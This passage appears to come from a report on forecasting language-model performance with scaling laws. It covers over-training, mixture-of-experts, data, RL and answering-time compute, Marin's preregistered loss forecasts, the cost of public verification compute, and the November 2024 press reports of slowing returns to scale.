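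The terms of L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β stay the same, but compute alone no longer determines the loss. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fitted values predict a loss of 2.03 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters would reach the same loss with 3.7 times less training compute, but it would need almost four times as much compute to generate each token. Someone who knew only the small model's training compute and assumed a compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens would predict a loss of 1.99.

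The formula predicts the results of over-trained models fairly well. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fitted it to the runs that used less compute in several public collections, then predicted the results of roughly the tenth that used the most. The typical error was 2.3 per cent on DeepMind's runs and 3.7 per cent on Gadre and colleagues' runs, which go up to about 640 tokens per parameter.

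### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameter count N therefore splits into total and active parameters. Training compute depends on the active parameters, while the penalty for limited size, A/N^α, probably depends on both. This makes the constant A uncertain, and also α if developers change the share of active parameters as their models grow.

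DeepSeek V3, an open model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters gives a training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10^25, 18 times as much. The re-fitted formula predicts a loss of 1.95 with the first parameter count and 1.89 with the second. This difference in loss is slightly larger than the one DeepMind's formula predicts between models near the EU and former US compute thresholds.

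### Better, synthetic and repeated data

Data quality can change the exponents. In *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), DeepSeek fitted the same kind of law to three datasets, measuring model size in operations per token. The best model size grew with training compute C as C^0.450 on DeepSeek's early data, C^0.524 on its improved data and C^0.578 on OpenWebText2, a smaller and more carefully filtered public collection. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model would be 22 times larger on the early data and 54 times larger on OpenWebText2. DeepSeek concluded that developers with better data should put more of any extra compute into model size. However, DeepSeek relied on its own assessment of data quality, and the three datasets may differ in other ways.

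Synthetic data, which is text written by other models, can also change B and β. It also makes training compute harder to account for. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a large model's training compute should count towards the total for a small model trained on text the large one wrote.

Repeated data puts the whole formula in doubt, because it treats four passes over a trillion tokens as equal to one pass over four trillion. On a public collection of runs with repeated data, Bryant and Liu found a typical error of 9.3 per cent, four times the error on DeepMind's runs. They propose this replacement:

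L = E + (L_0 − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ.

Here T is the number of training tokens including repeats, D is the number of distinct tokens, and L_0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The last term of h grows when a large model trains on too little distinct text and starts to memorise it. Bryant and Liu report that their formula beat the alternatives in 16 of 18 tests. But it has eight free parameters, which a small set of runs may determine even less well than Chinchilla's five, and its constants hold for only one training recipe.

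### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Performance here is usually a pass rate, which can't exceed 100 per cent, so the power law for loss doesn't apply. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

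R = R_0 + (A − R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R_0 is the pass rate before RL and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. These are not the A and B in Chinchilla's law. Suppose R_0 is 0.25, A is 0.61 and B is 2. The pass rate is then 0.430 at C_mid, 0.574 at three times that compute and 0.606 at nine times, so the first tripling adds about 14 percentage points and the second adds about 3.

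The team, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They mainly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems, and the model attempted each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. For the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the unstable opening stretch, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. A curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours of training a larger mixture-of-experts model also matched the results up to 45,000.

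The ceiling depended on the recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while three repeats of one recipe differed by only about 0.02. Some methods that looked better at small budgets ended up worse. An outsider therefore can't know a developer's ceiling without knowing its recipe.

These extrapolations covered only a factor of two to three in compute. Each curve applies to one model and one dataset, and Khatri and colleagues leave a law that spans different model sizes to future work. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most RL runs stop long before the plateau appears. Over that range, a straight line in the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve, although the line has no ceiling. Both the line and the curve gave reliable predictions up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable ones in coding and planning.

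### Compute spent at answering time

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and developers can let a model try a problem several times. Neither changes L(N,D), but both make loss a weaker guide to ability, because the same trained model can get different scores depending on how long it reasons and how many attempts it gets. For example, if a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, 20 independent attempts will solve it 88 per cent of the time.

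Khatri and colleagues found that raising the limit on answer length during RL from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but lifted the fitted performance ceiling. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens and attempts produced it.

### What a single compute figure leaves out

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many tasks. Each earlier generation used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and continuing that pattern would take 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI thinks OpenAI got better returns from reinforcement learning on a smaller model. It roughly estimates that the new reasoning methods let developers cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. A forecaster who applied a scaling law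 to training compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model.

The figures above cover only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are counted. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, or 9.6 per cent. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

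The inputs are uncertain too. Epoch AI took OpenAI's total from press reports on investor documents, which included a projection for the last quarter. It had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. It also had to assume that training OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train the models they were built on.

When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders estimate the compute of the final training run from the chips and time it used, its reported cost or the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't apply this method to reasoning models, because their scores also depend on the compute used to answer. According to its *Frontier labs don't use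 most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI had only limited data by May 2026 on closed frontier models released after early 2025. The reported fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute is therefore less certain for recent closed models.

### How much of frontier progress compute explains

The broadest public test of whether compute still matters is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson's *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), depended on compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50 to 69 per cent.

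In one analysis of 809 models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier, but only 32 per cent of the variation across all the models. The frontier result relies heavily on two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Meta published the size and token count of Llama 2, but OpenAI published neither for GPT-4.5.

Mertens and colleagues took their compute estimates for GPT-4.5 and 15 other proprietary models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by the analyst Alan Thompson. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6, or 4 × 10^27, FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 chips running at full 16-bit speed for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

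Log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The table shows recalculated estimates of how much of that rise compute explains, with the effect of compute held at 0.79. These estimates are illustrative, because new compute figures would also change the 0.79.

| Basis of the GPT-4.5 estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain explained by compute |
|---|---|---|
| LifeArchitect.ai, as used in the study | 4 × 10^27 | 2.9 |
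| Epoch AI's hardware ranges, with chips at 35 per cent of full speed | 1.1–4.9 × 10^26 | 1.7–2.2 |
| Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.5 |

Compute is the largest factor in every row, since Mertens and colleagues attribute only 0.7 to progress shared across the field and 0.3 to the developer's own methods. But its share of the gain ranges from about 60 per cent to more than 100 per cent. For the numbers in the first row to add up, the study has to treat GPT-4.5 as unusually inefficient.

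The last row can't settle the matter, because inferring compute from benchmark scores assumes that compute predicts those scores. The LifeArchitect.ai figures may have the same weakness. Alan Thompson used benchmark performance and information about chips to estimate the size of xAI's Grok-3, although his figure of 3 trillion parameters later matched the company's.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 estimated models and again found that scale was the largest factor. The top model was then DeepSeek V3, which they put at 10^25.8 FLOP, the figure one gets by counting all its parameters. With only active parameters counted, compute would explain about 0.5 of the gain instead of 1.5. Their appendix gives the total gain as 2.5, as in the main analysis, but the two scores it lists imply 1.8. Compute's share of that 1.8 would fall from about four fifths to roughly a quarter,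 so this check supports the 80 to 90 per cent figure much less than it seems to.

The finding that more compute goes with better scores is much safer, because it also appears among open models with published sizes and token counts. It is harder to judge how strong the relationship is among the largest models. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.47 among the larger half of the main developers' models, compared with 1.10 among the smaller half. Returns may have fallen, or the study may have overstated the compute of the largest models, which would flatten the measured slope. The sample's 809 entries are also less varied than they appear, because many are variants of the same base models.

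### The case that the trends survive

Some researchers argue that changes in training practice mostly alter the constants in a scaling law and leave the trend intact. A better recipe would then have the same effect as multiplying the available compute, and progress would continue at the old slope from a higher starting point. Mertens and colleagues tested this by letting the effect of compute vary between three release periods, and found no significant change. But their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fall of a third or a rise of over 80 per cent in that effect by the last period.

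In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on or above the pretraining trend, despite reports that large training runs had disappointed. The comparison relies on the claim that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because compute for reinforcement learning (RL) was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. Khatri and colleagues found that many recipe choices mainly changed how quickly RL approached its performance ceiling.

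The argument is convincing for pretraining loss over short extrapolations. It is weaker when the training data changes, since DeepSeek's exponents changed with the data, and weaker still for RL, where different training recipes had different performance ceilings. Even a change in a constant can matter to a forecast. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gain in efficiency is equivalent to about 1.4 years of compute growth.

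### A procedure for widening the forecast

1. Write down the recipe behind the law: architecture, data, number of passes, tokens per parameter, any RL, and the quantity the law predicts.
2. List every known or likely difference in the model to be forecast. If the developer hasn't disclosed a point, assume that its practice could lie anywhere in the range seen in recent open models.
3. Decide for each difference what it puts in doubt, using the table.
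4. Combine the resulting ranges, and make a separate forecast where the formula itself no longer applies.

| Difference | What is in doubt | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Over-training | The shortcut from compute to loss | Predict from N and D, or try ratios from 20 to 1,000 tokens per parameter |
| Mixture of experts | A, perhaps α | Calculate with active and with total parameters and keep both results |
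| Better or synthetic data | B and β, and E if the test text changes | Try exponents for model size from 0.45 to 0.58 |
| Repeated data | The whole formula | Use a law that separates distinct from repeated tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | The whole formula | Without a curve for the same recipe, treat the ceiling as unknown; with one, extrapolate two- to threefold |
| Answering-time compute | The link from loss to ability | Forecast scores for a stated number of tokens and attempts |

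For example, suppose a forecaster's estimate of a model's compute could be wrong by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the allowance for over-training by a factor of 2, and the allowance for better methods by a factor of 3 (the last two figures are invented). If the errors are independent, the combined factor is 4.6, found by adding the squares of the factors' logarithms, taking the square root, and converting back from logarithms. If the errors are all in the same direction, the factors multiply to give 13.

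An error in the scaling exponent matters more the further a forecast extrapolates. With the re-fitted Chinchilla values, the reducible loss falls as C^-0.178. An error of 0.02 in that exponent is equivalent to a factor of 1.3 in compute when extrapolating tenfold and 2.2 when extrapolating a thousandfold. Including the larger figure raises the combined factor from 4.6 to 5.5, or about a year of compute growth in either direction. That range covers only pretraining loss, so a forecast of what the model can do needs a further allowance for RL and for the compute used when answering.

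## Checking developers against open models, academic studies and public compute

Outsiders who can't inspect a developer's training runs can train their own models and test how well scaling laws predict the results. This can't reveal what happened inside the company, but it shows how accurate a careful forecast can be. The best-documented test comes from Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University in 2024. All its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit.

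### Delphi's registered forecast

Will Held and the Marin community described the test in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*, a May 2026 post on Open Athena's blog. The code is in Marin's public GitHub repository, and anyone can download the models and the data behind each chart in the post. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the public description of one of the models, divides the project into a training recipe, a suite of models trained with it, and a scaling law fitted to the smaller models to predict the larger ones.

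The recipe turns a compute budget into a full set of training instructions. All the models are dense transformers trained on one mix of public web pages, code and mathematical text. The recipe multiplies the learning rate by (T_0/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T_0 is 2.5 billion. This factor is 0.19 for the largest model. The batch size also varies, from 131,000 tokens per step in one of the smaller runs to 8.4 million in the largest. OpenAI's 2020 study kept its batch size fixed, and Porian and colleagues found that this distorted its result.

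Marin fitted the law to IsoFLOP profiles at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. One run at the highest budget had 6.7 billion parameters but only 7 billion training tokens, so the model was larger than the optimal size for that budget. Marin held back models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP for testing, and trained with several random seeds so that outsiders could see how much results vary by chance.

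The team registered its forecast for the 10^23 FLOP run before training. Marin reports that the model has 25 billion parameters, trained on 628 billion tokens, and reached a final loss within 0.2 per cent of the forecast. The run used about 300 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the forecast. Delphi therefore meets the requirements for grade 5 on the scale for grading claims.

### Converting the error into compute

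A small percentage error in the loss can be equivalent to a much larger percentage of compute. At 10^23 FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fit of the Chinchilla law gives a compute-optimal loss of 2.032, of which 1.817 is irreducible and 0.215 is reducible. An error of 0.2 per cent, like Delphi's, is 0.0041, or 1.9 per cent of the reducible part. The reducible loss falls as C^-0.178, so making up the difference takes 1.019^(1/0.178) = 1.11 times the compute, or about 11 per cent more. This figure is only an illustration for Delphi, which used different data and has its own irreducible loss.

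By the same calculation, a 1 per cent error is equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 in compute, or four months of growth at the frontier's rate of fivefold a year. A forecast that the loss would not improve from 2.42, the formula's value for 3 × 10^20 FLOP, would have been about 19 per cent too high.

Delphi's forecast is strong evidence that one recipe scaled regularly over this range. It is weaker evidence for the fitting method, because Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits to ladders including Delphi's can differ at least 14-fold in compute when extrapolated this far. Marin chose a fit that worked, but one success doesn't show how often it would work again.

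Because the models are public, others can vary the test. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* examines Delphi models after midtraining, an extra stage of training on a different mix of data. It fits L = E + A/(C/10^18)^α to their loss on mathematical text at the small compute budgets and tests the fit's predictions at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Readers can remove the largest runs from the fit and see the predictions get worse until, with enough runs removed, the fit fails. The page also has a version without E, the level that loss approaches as compute grows, and this version predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

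### Forecasting benchmarks in two steps

Marin also forecasts scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP score near chance on such tests, which leaves forecasters little to extrapolate. But the probability these models assign to the right answer still rises with scale. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.10 and a wrong answer 0.50, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.40. The right answer is three times as probable under the larger model, but both models get the question wrong.

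Marin therefore first predicts a continuous measure from compute. For multiple-choice tests, this measure is based on the log probabilities the model gives the answer choices. For other tests, it is bits per byte, a form of loss. Marin then converts the measure into a score using an S-shaped curve fitted to models from outside the project.

The conversion assumes that Marin's models turn probabilities into correct answers in the same way as those other models. That may not hold for a developer that trains heavily on exam-style questions. Lourie and colleagues' finding that most tasks didn't follow a simple law is another reason for caution. The 0.2 per cent error applies only to the loss.

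### Marin's later forecasts and their misses

Marin soon moved from dense models to mixtures of experts. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026), Marin co-founder Percy Liang announced that the team had preregistered a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Two more runs followed.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Forecast | Reported result |
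|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters | 10^23 | Loss, from runs 300 times smaller | Within 0.2 per cent |
| 129 billion parameters, 16 billion active | 10^23 | Loss of 2.252 | Within 1 per cent |
| Snowball, 67 billion parameters, 2 billion active | 1.2 × 10^23 | A loss target | Within 1 per cent |
| 535 billion parameters, 23 billion active | 2.5 × 10^24 | Loss on Paloma, a standard collection of texts, from runs 300 times smaller | In line with the forecast in early September 2026; training ended on 5 November |

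Hall (2026) reports the result for the 129-billion-parameter model in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. "Within 1 per cent" allows any final loss from about 2.23 to 2.27. According to an automated summary of Liang's announcement, the run beat its forecast. A lower loss than predicted means the model did better than expected, but it is still a forecasting error, and a team can beat its forecasts every time by registering cautious ones.

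Marin's largest forecast has this problem. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. The team then changed the data mix partway through. If the final loss is lower than the forecast, outsiders will have to work out how much of the difference came from the changes and how much from an error in the scaling law. Marin could have separated the two by registering an upper and a lower limit, and by forecasting the effect of each change before making it.

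Marin's record may also make scaling look more predictable than it is. Larry Dial, who led the design, explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) that the team wanted an architecture it was confident would scale predictably. It had also just completed two runs without sudden jumps in the loss, and didn't want to lose that evidence by changing the design much. This was a sensible way to use a donated cluster, but it means the forecasts were tested on cautious designs, and frontier developers may take more risks.

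Outsiders can judge this partly because Marin publishes its failures. According to Marin's retrospective, an earlier 32-billion-parameter model became unstable at around 70,000 to 80,000 training steps, and the team had to change the architecture. Small experiments before the 535-billion-parameter run showed that the original learning rate for one component was close to causing instability, which a chart of final losses would not have shown. At that rate, the largest spike in a measure of instability was about 6 times the median. It was about 60 times the median when the rate was raised by 20 per cent, and about 700 times when the rate was raised by 40 per cent.

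Hall reports that the 129-billion-parameter model's recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's in theory and 3.6 times in practice on the chips used, so Marin was replacing Delphi's recipe in the month it published the results. Anyone who used Delphi's fitted law to predict the new model would have misjudged compute by far more than 11 per cent, even though the law had just passed its test.

### What other open evidence can test

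Some companies release a model's parameters and publish part of the scaling ladder behind it. Meta's report on Llama 3 includes IsoFLOP profiles with budgets up to 10^22 FLOP, which helped Meta choose the size of a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also used a two-step method, much as Marin did later, to forecast the model's score on a set of science questions, and reported that the forecast was slightly too low. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its small runs had predicted the loss of models trained with up to 1,000 times as much compute. Anyone can measure these finished models' losses on a text of their choice. But the companies published the forecasts and results together, so outsiders can't confirm which came first or how many ladders the companies tried.

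Fully open suites also provide the training data, the code and models saved during training. Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, has 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of text or a version without duplicates, so researchers can isolate the effect of size. Copyright complaints later led to the removal of the text collection, which made the training harder to repeat. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is larger and more recent. Researchers predicted task results for two OLMo models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion, using a ladder of smaller models that used 1 per cent as much compute as the targets. The larger target took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, four times as much as Delphi's largest run.

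Academic studies can vary training conditions more freely than a company planning a product can. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three datasets for *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They used experiments with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the compute-optimal amount. Delphi also extrapolated across a 300-fold increase in compute, but its target run used over ten times as much compute as theirs.

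Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, using budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, and compared their losses on different kinds of text. The gaps between kinds of text changed in different ways as compute grew, which an average loss hides. A regulator may therefore learn little from a developer's smooth curve about the kind of text the regulator cares about, even if the curve is accurate.

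Differences in training data limit how far any of these results generalize. According to *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), a standard scaling law applies only to the data distribution used to fit it. The paper proposes predicting the loss on one distribution from the loss on another, which could help outsiders apply results from one dataset to another. But to use this method on a private recipe, they would still need some results from models trained on the private data.

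Researchers can fit observational scaling laws without training any models. They collect the scores and training compute of many released models and look for a common pattern. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this with about 100 models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most differences in scores, and that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities.

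Prescriptive scaling, introduced in February 2026, estimates the highest score a developer can expect for a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits an S-shaped curve to about the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. This upper boundary stayed mostly stable over time on the tasks studied, except in mathematics, where it kept rising. An anonymous rerun with 3,663 models, *OpenReview IkjsHRpuYY · released-data reproduction*, matched all six published estimates at 10^24 FLOP to within 0.0005. The rerun confirms the calculations but uses the same data, so it can't correct errors in the compute figures or scores.

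| Evidence | What it can test | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Registered open forecasts, such as Delphi | Whether outsiders can predict the loss of a known recipe in advance | Whether a private recipe scales in the same way |
| Ladders from open-weight developers | The fitted formula and the finished model's loss | The order of forecast and result; missing runs |
| Fully open suites, such as Pythia and OLMo | The effects of size, data and length of training | Recipes and scales that the suite doesn't cover |
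| Observational laws | Whether a model's score is unusual for its compute | The cause of a high score; models with unknown compute |

Observational laws are the only ones of the four that can include a closed frontier model, but they need an estimate of its compute that doesn't come from benchmark scores. Scores can rise just because test questions leaked into the training data. A closed model far from the trend is a reason to ask questions, while one on the trend only mildly supports the developer's account.

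### Open-weight developers have interests too

Open-weight companies publish their models' parameters, but they still benefit from claiming that their recipes scale well, because such claims help them compete for customers and investment. The chipmaker Nvidia gains from the belief that more compute brings better models. It has made large investments in the open-weight companies Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Marin sells nothing, but it received the compute for its largest run as a gift from the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife.

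None of this shows that anyone distorted a result. Marin's public logs and dated forecasts would make distortion hard to hide, but a company that releases only a finished model and a chart could hide it more easily. So a forecaster should give more weight to an open ladder with a full list of runs than to an open model without one. Two ladders from developers with opposing interests, such as a chip supplier and a company selling a method that needs fewer chips, would be even better.

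### How large the gap is

Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Delphi's largest run used about 10^23 FLOP, one 5,000th of that, and Marin's 535-billion-parameter model used about one 200th. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed, at the 16-bit precision common in training, does about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 10^23 FLOP takes 56,000 chip-hours, which cost about $110,000 at $2 an hour. The table applies the same assumptions to other runs.

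| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Reported cost | Cost at the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi's largest model | 1 × 10^23 | Not reported | $0.11 million |
| Magic, second-largest run | 1.6 × 10^23 | About $0.5 million | $0.18 million |
| Magic, largest run | 1.6 × 10^24 | About $4 million | $1.8 million |
| Arcee AI's Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | About $20 million | $1.5 million |
| Marin, 535 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10^24 | Donated chips | $2.8 million |
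| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | Not reported | $560 million |

Actual costs are higher. Magic's figures, which nobody outside the company has audited, imply $0.25–0.32 million per 10^23 FLOP. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* gives the model's 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, from which its compute can be calculated. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts the cost of training on 2,048 chips for 33 days at roughly $20 million. That is about $12 per chip-hour, far above the assumed $2, so the total probably includes other expenses.

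Large mixture-of-experts runs also fall short of the assumed efficiency. Marin's run took about 80 days on 768 GB200 chips, or 4.7 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. That is slightly less than the rate assumed for an H100, although a GB200's peak speed is about two and a half times as high. A budget for public verification should therefore allow about $0.3 million per 10^23 FLOP.

Open projects are behind in methods as well as scale, so more chips alone would not close the gap. In *Post-Training in the Open* (2026), Ben Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and the best closed models may be further ahead.

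### What public programmes could pay for

Several governments offer researchers computing time, but the programmes differ in how much of it a verification project could use:

- The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It pools computing time from federal agencies and companies, and researchers apply for a share of it project by project.
- The UK AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips.
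- EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, has JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 chips of the same kind.
- CalCompute, a planned public cluster in California, is still at the design stage. A 2025 state law requires a report on how to build it by 1 January 2027.

A GH200 has about the same peak training speed as an H100. If a verification project received a tenth of Isambard-AI or JUPITER and ran at half that speed, its runs would take roughly the following times.

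| Training compute (FLOP) | A tenth of Isambard-AI | A tenth of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 4 days | 1 day |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | 107 days | 24 days |
| 10^25 | 430 days | 98 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 59 years | 13 years |

Either machine could easily repeat Delphi, but neither could repeat Grok 4's training run. JUPITER could support a run of Marin's current size even at half the assumed efficiency. The gap between public and frontier compute will probably grow, because the UK plans to expand its research resource twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year, while frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year.

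A public ladder can still be useful if it stops short of the frontier. If extrapolating by a factor of 300 is reasonable, a ladder has to reach about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to predict a result at 5 × 10^26. One run of that size would cost about $5 million at $0.3 million per 10^23 FLOP, and an IsoFLOP profile with eight such runs would cost about $40 million. A national programme could afford the single run, and several programmes together could afford the profile. The prediction would cover a public recipe at frontier scale and so show what returns to expect from known methods. A developer claiming much better returns would then have more to explain.

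### How to allocate the time

Testing existing models is the cheapest useful work. Measuring the loss of a dense 400-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP (two per parameter for each token), which costs about $900 at the assumed rate for an H100. A programme could test every major open-weight model on the same new text each year, which would give forecasters comparable losses that developers had not selected.

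New training runs should mostly be used to test repeated forecasts at around 10^23 FLOP, since ten runs at that scale use no more compute than one at 10^24. Suppose a team gives ranges that should contain the result 90 per cent of the time but actually contain it only 70 per cent of the time. A single forecast would still probably succeed, so its success would reveal little. Ten independent forecasts would all succeed with probability 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent.

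A Delphi-style test might, for example, train eight models at each of five small compute budgets, with three more runs at 10^22 FLOP and one target run at 10^23 FLOP. The small runs would together take less than 4 per cent of the target run's compute, and the whole test would take about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A programme with $10 million could run ten such tests for about $4 million and train one model at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for about $5 million. The remaining $1 million would pay for tests of open models and for a second team to repeat runs.

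Reviewers should choose most of the recipes, because teams that choose their own have a reason to pick designs they already expect to behave well. The ten tests should include repeated data, mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, since published scaling laws are least reliable there. Each team should register a range for the result before it receives its computing time, keep to the registered recipe or run a control, and publish every run, including those it abandons. The programme should base future allocations on complete reporting, not on successful forecasts, so that teams aren't penalised for publishing a forecast that was wrong.

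## Weighing press leaks and rumours about returns to scale

Open projects can test how a public recipe scales, but they can't show how a company's largest training run went. Until the developer publishes results, news of such a run comes mostly from employees who talk to reporters or from documents that become public by accident. In November 2024, three news organisations reported that the newest large models had improved less than their makers had hoped. In March 2026, a rumour and an accidental disclosure suggested the opposite.

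### The reports of November 2024

The first report concerned Orion, the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati of The Information wrote that improvement in OpenAI's language models appeared to be slowing. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it improved on earlier models far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee said it was better at language tasks but might not be better at coding. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) summarised the story on 9 November, and Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes its main passages.

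Reuters followed on 11 November with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), which cited three unnamed sources who said that researchers at major laboratories had met delays and disappointing results while trying to beat GPT-4. The story did not mention Orion. It also quoted people by name, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had left OpenAI earlier that year to found a rival company, which was working on an alternative approach.

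Bloomberg's report of 13 November, which NDTV republished, was the most specific about its sources. Two people said that Orion had not reached the performance OpenAI wanted and that, as of late summer, it had struggled with coding questions outside its training data. Three people said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Two people described difficulties with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. One of them said the model beat the older version on evaluations, but by less than it should have given its size and cost.

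None of these accounts compared a model's loss with the loss that a scaling law had predicted. The employees compared Orion with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is a poor comparison because earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Orion was a smaller step. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was at the "next order of magnitude", or about ten times GPT-4. Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute raises a test score from 50 to 69 per cent, while a hundred times would raise it from 50 to 83. Employees would therefore have seen a much smaller jump even if the scaling law had held.

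Dataconomy (2024) reported that Orion had matched GPT-4 after only 20 per cent of its training. If the whole run used ten times GPT-4's compute, OpenAI had by then used twice as much compute as it had for GPT-4. Matching GPT-4 at about that point is not evidence that scaling had failed.

### How the developers replied

OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters and Bloomberg. On 14 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall", which Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024) described as an apparent response to fears of a slowdown. Altman didn't dispute any particular claim about Orion, though Windows Central reported that he had called an earlier story in The Verge, which said Orion would launch in December, "fake news".

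Google DeepMind told Bloomberg that it was pleased with Gemini's progress. Anthropic referred Bloomberg to a podcast in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would bet on scaling laws continuing but was "not certain of that". Marketing AI Institute quotes an OpenAI employee who insisted that the traditional scaling laws still held. All these statements could be true even if the reports were accurate, and the companies would probably have made them either way, so they should hardly change a forecaster's estimate.

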